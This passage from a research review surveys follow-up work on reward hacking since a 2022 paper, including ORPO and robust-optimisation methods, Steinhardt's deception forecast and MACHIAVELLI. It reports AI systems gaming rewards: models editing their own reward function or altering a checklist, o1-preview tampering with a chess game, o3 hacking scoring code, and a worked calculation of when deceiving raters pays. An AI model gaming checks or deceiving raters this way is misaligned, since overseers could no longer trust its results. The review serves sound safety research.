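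Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on the three simulators and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. Agents trained on the repaired proxies beat the base policy in all four environments, and the method matched or beat every alternative by the end of training. Its advantage was smaller in the traffic simulator, where after two rounds of repair it only equalled standard RLHF, which learns a reward from scratch. One alternative also learned a correction to the proxy but drew both runs in each pair from the agent in training, and it did poorly even with many more comparisons. That makes sense if the agent always blocks the ramp, because the judge could then never compare blocking with merging.

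The researchers generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random error, instead of asking people to judge the runs, because paying experts for so many comparisons would have been too expensive. A single glucose run contains 5,760 insulin decisions, and a doctor might struggle to say which of two such records is better. The averages come from only three training runs per method. In the glucose simulator, training on the repaired proxy for longer than the repair process had used eventually made performance worse, which suggests that the repair had removed only the flaws the agent had already found.

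### Training for the worst case

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Liu, Sun and Zheng, starts from the same correlation as Laidlaw and colleagues but does not rely on the proxy being roughly right in any particular way. It considers every reward function that has the given correlation with the proxy under the base policy, finds the one that would be worst for the current agent, and trains the agent to do as well as possible on that. The worst reward has an exact formula, so the agent doesn't need a second agent to play against. In the same notation as before, the resulting guarantee is

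true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a divergence of 4, the newer bound is about 0.41, slightly more than the earlier bound's 0.375. But by simple algebra, both bounds are positive exactly when the square of the proxy gain exceeds (1 − r²)χ². The newer bound therefore guarantees a larger improvement but doesn't rule out reward hacking in any additional cases.

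In the experiments, the new method had better worst-case rewards than ORPO and was competitive on the true reward. The first result is unsurprising, since the new method optimises worst-case reward and ORPO doesn't. A more informative test, in the traffic and pandemic environments, scored the finished policies on 1,000 reward functions drawn at each of several levels of correlation. The new method had the highest average and the least variation over much of the range.

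ORPO's weakness came partly from its implementation. When Liu and colleagues trained ORPO's discriminator more thoroughly, the agent spent less time in situations that the base policy never visits, and its worst-case reward improved. The guarantees don't cover those situations, where the worst possible reward has no lower limit. The researchers excluded runs that entered them from the worst-case scores and separately reported how often this happened.

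Liu and colleagues also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed and acceleration. It did best when the assumption held, but less well when the true reward included something missing from the proxy. The pandemic proxy has this flaw because it leaves out political cost. Both versions also need a value for the correlation. They chose the value that gave the best worst-case result, and their choices ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This method avoids using the true reward, but it does not show what the real correlation is.

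### What became of Polynomaly

No later study appears to have tested detectors on Polynomaly, the 2022 paper's detection task. The three groups that reused the paper's simulators left the task out. They kept its main component, a trusted policy for comparison, but use it to guide training rather than for detection.

Their results also suggest why the Polynomaly baselines did so badly. Those detectors compared the actions two policies would choose, as the action penalty does, which misses small differences that add up. ORPO's discriminator compares occupancy measures instead, so it would be an obvious candidate for Polynomaly.

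Later research on detection has used other data. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) sorts reward hacking into six categories and proposes detectors, one of which checks for sudden jumps and other irregularities in the reward signal. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) built TRACE, a set of 517 records of AI systems writing code, covering 54 kinds of exploit. They found that language models spot reward hacks better when they can compare records than when they judge each one alone. Polynomaly also presented its policies in groups, but each group had at most 23, which may be too few for a useful benchmark.

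### Are these toy problems?

The simulators are established research tools that specialists in traffic, epidemics and diabetes care built for purposes other than demonstrating reward hacking. The glucose environment is based on an FDA-approved simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the three environments as "complex, realistic tasks", and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the tomato grid the only toy task they consider. These descriptions are fair by the standards of reinforcement learning research, since the pandemic agent receives 312 numbers at each step and the traffic agent controls ten accelerations at once.

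The experiments need realistic rewards as well as a realistic simulation. The FDA's approval concerns how a simulated body responds to insulin and food, not whether anyone would train an insulin pump on a particular proxy or whether the "true" reward is what patients want. In 2022, Pan and colleagues chose both the proxy rewards and the true rewards, so they could influence whether a proxy failed and how badly.

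In the glucose environment, the 2022 paper used health risk as the proxy and cost as the true reward, so the agent "failed" by keeping the patient healthier at greater expense. All three later papers reverse these roles, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they use the same configurations as both earlier papers. The new version is a much better example of reward hacking, because few people would defend an insulin pump that saves money by letting blood sugar run out of control. But it can't confirm the 2022 result, in which the agent neglected cost rather than health.

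The pandemic environment's specification changed less, but the agent behaves differently. The larger networks in the 2022 paper imposed restrictions early and kept the average level low. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe an agent that keeps restrictions high even when few people are infected, which is easier to call a failure. How large a failure it is depends on the weight given to political cost. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, that weight is 10, the same as for infections, and no measurement outside the simulator determines it.

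The three borrowed proxies all replace or omit something that matters, which the 2022 paper called ontological misspecification. The studies leave out the proxies that only got the weights wrong, most of which did no harm as networks grew. They also leave out Riverraid, the only environment where larger networks never lowered the true reward. This selection is sensible for testing ways to prevent reward hacking, since a method can't prevent hacking that doesn't occur. But it makes the failure of every unprotected agent in these studies weak evidence of how often proxies fail in general.

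These studies provide good evidence that the highway result was not a fluke. Laidlaw and colleagues trained five agents on average speed without protection, and the typical one scored about 25 times worse than human-like driving. Their group was not entirely separate from the original one, because one member, Dragan, had supervised Bhatia's doctorate. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, at Stanford and Edinburgh, describe the same blocked ramp. None of the three papers repeats the comparison of network sizes, so they neither support nor weaken the 2022 claims about capability and sudden thresholds.

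## Where did the authors take the work next, and do its findings hold for language models?

After 2022, the paper's three authors turned to other work. Steinhardt used the paper's results to forecast how future language models might fail. Pan built tests of how language models behave when pursuing a goal, and Bhatia mostly studied how to get better rewards in the first place.

### Steinhardt's forecast

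In an early 2023 essay, Steinhardt predicted that larger language models could develop two abilities that lead to more reward hacking. One is optimization, meaning choosing from a wide range of actions according to their long-term consequences. The other is deception, defined as fooling the human supervisor instead of doing the task because fooling them earns at least as much reward. A model can deceive in this sense without intending to.

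The essay relies on the 2022 paper for the claim that more optimization power leads to more reward hacking. Steinhardt uses the term in nearly the same sense and cites the experiments on network size, training time and precision of control. He doesn't mention that four of the nine proxies did no harm, or that the evidence on training time came from a single Atari game. He illustrates the claim with an imagined personal assistant that looks after a user's long-term success and well-being. A rewarding job may also be stressful, so the assistant could do well on both counts by gradually persuading the user to settle for easier goals.

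The argument about deception comes with a small calculation. Suppose people rate a model's answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that goes unnoticed gets 6.5, and a deceptive answer that the rater catches gets 1. If the model gets away with deception with probability p, its average rating for deceiving is

6.5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 5.5p.

The average rating for deception exceeds 6 only if its success rate, p, is above about 91 percent. At 90 percent, deception averages 5.95 and honesty is the better choice. At 92 percent, it averages 6.06, and a model that maximises its rating would deceive every time. Steinhardt expects the real change to be more gradual because the chance of success varies from question to question, so deception would start on the questions where it is easiest and then spread to others.

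Harsh punishment here has the drawback of delaying deception until the model is harder to catch. If raters gave a caught deception 4 instead of 1, deceiving would raise the model's average rating once it worked 80 percent of the time, and raters would catch at most one attempt in five. With a rating of 1, they would see no attempts until the model could fool them ten times out of eleven.

The switch works differently from the one in the highway merge, though the two look similar. At the 91 percent threshold, deception and honesty earn the same rating, so the proxy reward wouldn't jump when the model changed its behaviour, as it did in the 2022 experiments. Steinhardt's example also assumes that the model acts on its true chance of success. A model that learns by trial and error would have to try deceiving people and succeed before training could reinforce deception, and raters might catch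 some of those early attempts.

Steinhardt thought it more than 50 percent likely that both emergent deception and emergent optimization would lead to reward hacking in future models. He gave no deadline and didn't specify how often or how severely the models would have to hack their rewards, so the forecast is easy to fulfil and hard to refute.

In an earlier essay, Steinhardt asked how reward hacking depends on the quality of supervision as well as on the capacity of the model, which the 2022 experiments had left open. He expected better supervision to reduce hacking and greater capacity to increase it, and wanted to know how much more easily a network fools people who have 5 seconds to think than people who have 2 or 30 minutes. He also compared AI to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium that would have done nothing at 56 layers but, if left alone at 57, would have killed everyone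 nearby. Enrico Fermi knew the threshold beforehand because he had a good theory and monitored the pile carefully, and Steinhardt thought AI researchers lacked both the theory and the monitoring. One remedy he proposed was to study the internal workings of networks. He later co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, which is consistent with that proposal but doesn't show that the 2022 paper led to the lab.

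### Pan's tests of language models

The *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* lists Pan among the Future of Life Institute's fellows, for research on alignment, adversarial robustness and anomaly detection. Polynomaly was also about anomaly detection. Pan's best-known later project is MACHIAVELLI (2023), a benchmark written with nine colleagues, not including Bhatia or Steinhardt. It consists of 134 text-based choose-your-own-adventure games. *BELLS* (2024), which reuses the games, reports that they contain 572,322 annotated scenes.

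An agent in these games earns points and achievements, while the annotations record the harm it does. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes the scoring, which covers power-seeking, thirteen kinds of ethical violation, and disutility. The power score adds up the agent's physical power in watts, its money, its well-being and its influence in each scene, and averages the totals over several playthroughs. This resembles the 2022 experiments, with game points as the proxy reward and the annotations covering what the points leave out. But MACHIAVELLI has no single true reward, so it doesn't determine whether an agent that wins by lying has done well or badly overall.

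Pan and colleagues ran both reinforcement learning agents and language models through the games. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) reviews their results and reports that language models instructed to behave ethically did marginally worse on deception and better on every other measure. It also points out that betrayal may sometimes have been the more ethical option, which would make the annotations themselves an imperfect proxy. These results concern the effect of instructions and don't show whether a stronger agent does more harm in pursuit of the same points.

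Other researchers have used the games for their own purposes. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* tests a way of steering agents while they play, using the ten test games with the widest range of ethical problems. *BELLS* tests whether a detector can tell from the record of a game if a hidden prompt had steered the agent towards unethical behaviour. This resembles the task in Polynomaly, but the documented influence is MACHIAVELLI.

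Pan and Steinhardt worked together again, with Erik Jones and Meena Jagadeesan, on *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). The paper describes reward hacking that arises during use, without further training, when a model sees the effects of its earlier outputs and adjusts. A model asked to raise engagement on Twitter can look at its previous posts and make the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. Testing with a fixed set of prompts would not reveal this, because nothing in the test reacts to what the model writes. More rounds of feedback have roughly the effect that longer training had in Riverraid.

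*Honesty to Subterfuge* reports similar behavior in two public OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In earlier work, researchers trained models on a series of easily exploited tasks, and some of the models then edited their own reward function or altered a checklist to look more successful. The two OpenAI models gamed their tasks without this training, by reflecting on their attempts and trying again.

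Later in 2024, Pan and Steinhardt published LatentQA with Lijie Chen. It trains a language model to answer questions about another model's internal activity, so it is more about oversight than reward hacking.

### Bhatia's work on better rewards

Bhatia's next paper on the subject, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), began as doctoral work at Berkeley. It studies systems that infer a reward from human behaviour instead of taking it from a designer. Such a system needs a model of how people act on their goals. The usual model assumes that people make random mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones. Real people also have systematic biases, so the model is always somewhat wrong, and the paper examines how far this distorts the inferred reward.

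In the worst case, a small error in the model of the person distorts the inferred reward enormously. They proved that when actions are continuous, for any data and any assumed model, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation and whose inferred reward is still badly wrong. To put illustrative numbers on their example, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown taste, θ, determines whether they like high numbers (θ near 1) or low ones (θ near 0). If they pick 0.9, the usual model implies a high θ. But suppose people with a θ near 0 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a window around 0.9 that is a trillionth wide. They still land in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model describes them almost perfectly. Yet anyone who knew of this quirk would take 0.9 as overwhelming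 evidence of a low θ.

This person's quirk sits exactly where the data happen to fall, which is why Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice. They rule it out with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once a rising reward parameter has started to make an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

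(2/c) × D,

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds and D is the KL divergence between the person's real and assumed behaviour, averaged over the situations the person visits. Halving D halves the limit. The assumption can fail, and the paper includes a simple navigation task in which it does.

The paper also gives upper bounds on D for particular biases, but these can be very loose. One covers people who undervalue the future. Suppose a reward keeps 99 percent of its value for each step of delay in the model, but only 95 percent for the real person. With five possible actions and rewards no larger than 1, the formula only guarantees that D is at most 800, which is far too high to be useful.

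The experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds and in versions of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed player step by step from a near-perfect one towards an imitation of these people, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate. But every step moved the assumed player directly towards that imitation, so the test doesn't cover models that are wrong in other ways.

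A small error in a reward can still do great damage once an agent optimises that reward. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small disagreements between two rewards, so they measure errors in the reward rather than in the behaviour it produces, whereas the 2022 experiments examined the behaviour. Bhatia co-wrote both papers and they share a theme, but Hong and colleagues don't cite the earlier one. dblp also lists a 2023 paper on reward learning by Bhatia, Wenshuo Guo and Steinhardt, among a growing number of papers by Bhatia on language-model methods.

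Bhatia returned to reward hacking in *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023), a language-model paper on which he was the sixth of seven authors. *SuperHF* proposed a simpler alternative to RLHF. The language model writes 16 answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the language model trains on the highest-scoring answer as if it were an ordinary example to copy. The process repeats with other questions, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

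Without the penalty, the model earned the highest rewards but gave very similar answers. Adding the penalty lowered the reward slightly and kept the answers nearly as varied as the original model's. Some of the trained models added irrelevant platitudes to everything or claimed to work in technical support for a large company. Mukobi and colleagues measured reward hacking by the similarity between pairs of answers, which detects repetition but would miss a model that exploits the reward in many different ways.

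They also had GPT-4 compare answers from eight models. It ranked both RLHF models and one SuperHF model poorly, and the researchers suspect that these had overoptimised. The other SuperHF model, which had first been trained to follow instructions, ranked highest, although GPT-4's preferences were circular and this model lost a direct comparison with a simpler one. All eight models had about 7 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether larger models hack rewards more. On reward hacking, it cites Krakovna's collection of examples and the curves of Gao and colleagues. It also cites MACHIAVELLI as a precedent for using AI to evaluate AI, but it doesn't cite the 2022 paper. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, covers SuperHF, presenting it mainly as a data-efficient method.

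*SuperHF* discusses existential risk from AI in an appendix. The authors expect developers to train advanced systems with some form of RLHF, and they describe a future in which AI systems cause sudden, large-scale loss of life by "harmfully overoptimizing easy-to-measure proxies of human values". They also concede that an easier method could speed up investment in AI. The paper has seven authors, so the appendix isn't evidence of what Bhatia in particular thinks. The paper with Hong and Dragan acknowledges a grant to Bhatia from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk among other things, but a grant isn't a statement of opinion either. None of these papers contains a statement on AI risk by Bhatia alone.

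Bhatia was the fourth of six authors on *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett et al., 2024), which uses a language model to do part of the reward designer's job. Given a one-sentence description of a task, GPT-4 Turbo writes code that estimates a robot's progress. The method sorts these estimates into bins and rewards the robot for reaching bins it has rarely visited, as well as for finishing the task.

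On 20 tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, the method succeeded 59 percent of the time. It slightly outperformed Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes the whole reward, and needed 4 candidates per task compared with Eureka's 80. When Sarukkai and colleagues used the progress estimate directly as the reward, success fell to 45 percent. On the kettle task, it fell from 83 percent to zero, though they ran the direct version only once per task. They suggest that rewarding novelty is less sensitive to errors in the progress estimate, whereas even minor errors in an ordinary reward can stop a robot from learning.

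That sounds like the 2022 paper's misweighted proxies, but these robots did badly because they never learned the task, not because they found a way around it. The researchers could also measure success directly and used that measure to choose the best candidate, which a designer with only a proxy can't do. Sarukkai and colleagues don't cite the 2022 paper.

### Do stronger language models hack more?

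To repeat the 2022 test on language models, researchers would have models of different capability optimize the same flawed score, then check the real quality of the results. The closest controlled studies don't support the claim that more capable models exploit a flawed score more. In Gao and colleagues' work, the larger of two policies exploited the reward model no more than the smaller one. In the later study of training without a separate reward model, smaller models relied more on crude cues such as length. But both studies looked at written answers, which offer far fewer ways to cheat than a task in which the model can run code and change files.

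Evidence from such tasks suggests the opposite. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that older systems found their hacks by accident, while recent ones often reason about how people will evaluate them and then cheat on purpose, sometimes in several steps. In one of its examples, the research group Palisade told several language models to beat a strong program at chess. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 often tampered with the game on their own, while the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

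This compares models on the same task, but o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which developers train with additional reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. They therefore differ from the other two in training as well as in ability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares sibling models for this reason.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 hacked the scoring in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks and under 1 percent of its attempts at a larger, more general set. METR thought this was probably because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. The model's capability can't explain the difference, since the same model attempted both sets. The results are consistent with one finding from 2022, that a flawed score does harm only where the agent can reach a policy that exploits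 it.

Newer language models sometimes hack less than their predecessors, even when they are more capable. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its new models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, were both 65 percent less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks that particularly invite them. Anthropic had deliberately worked to reduce this behaviour between the two releases. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's claim was narrower, and covered agents that improve while the proxy stays fixed.

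The text a model is trained on can also affect how often it hacks its reward. In another experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents about reward hacking and then put them through ordinary further training. They used control documents to separate the effect of the text's claims from that of its vocabulary. Documents that described AI models as prone to reward hacking made the trained models hack more, with no difference in capability to explain the increase. A gap in hacking rates between two companies' models, or between two releases from one company, could therefore come partly from their training text.
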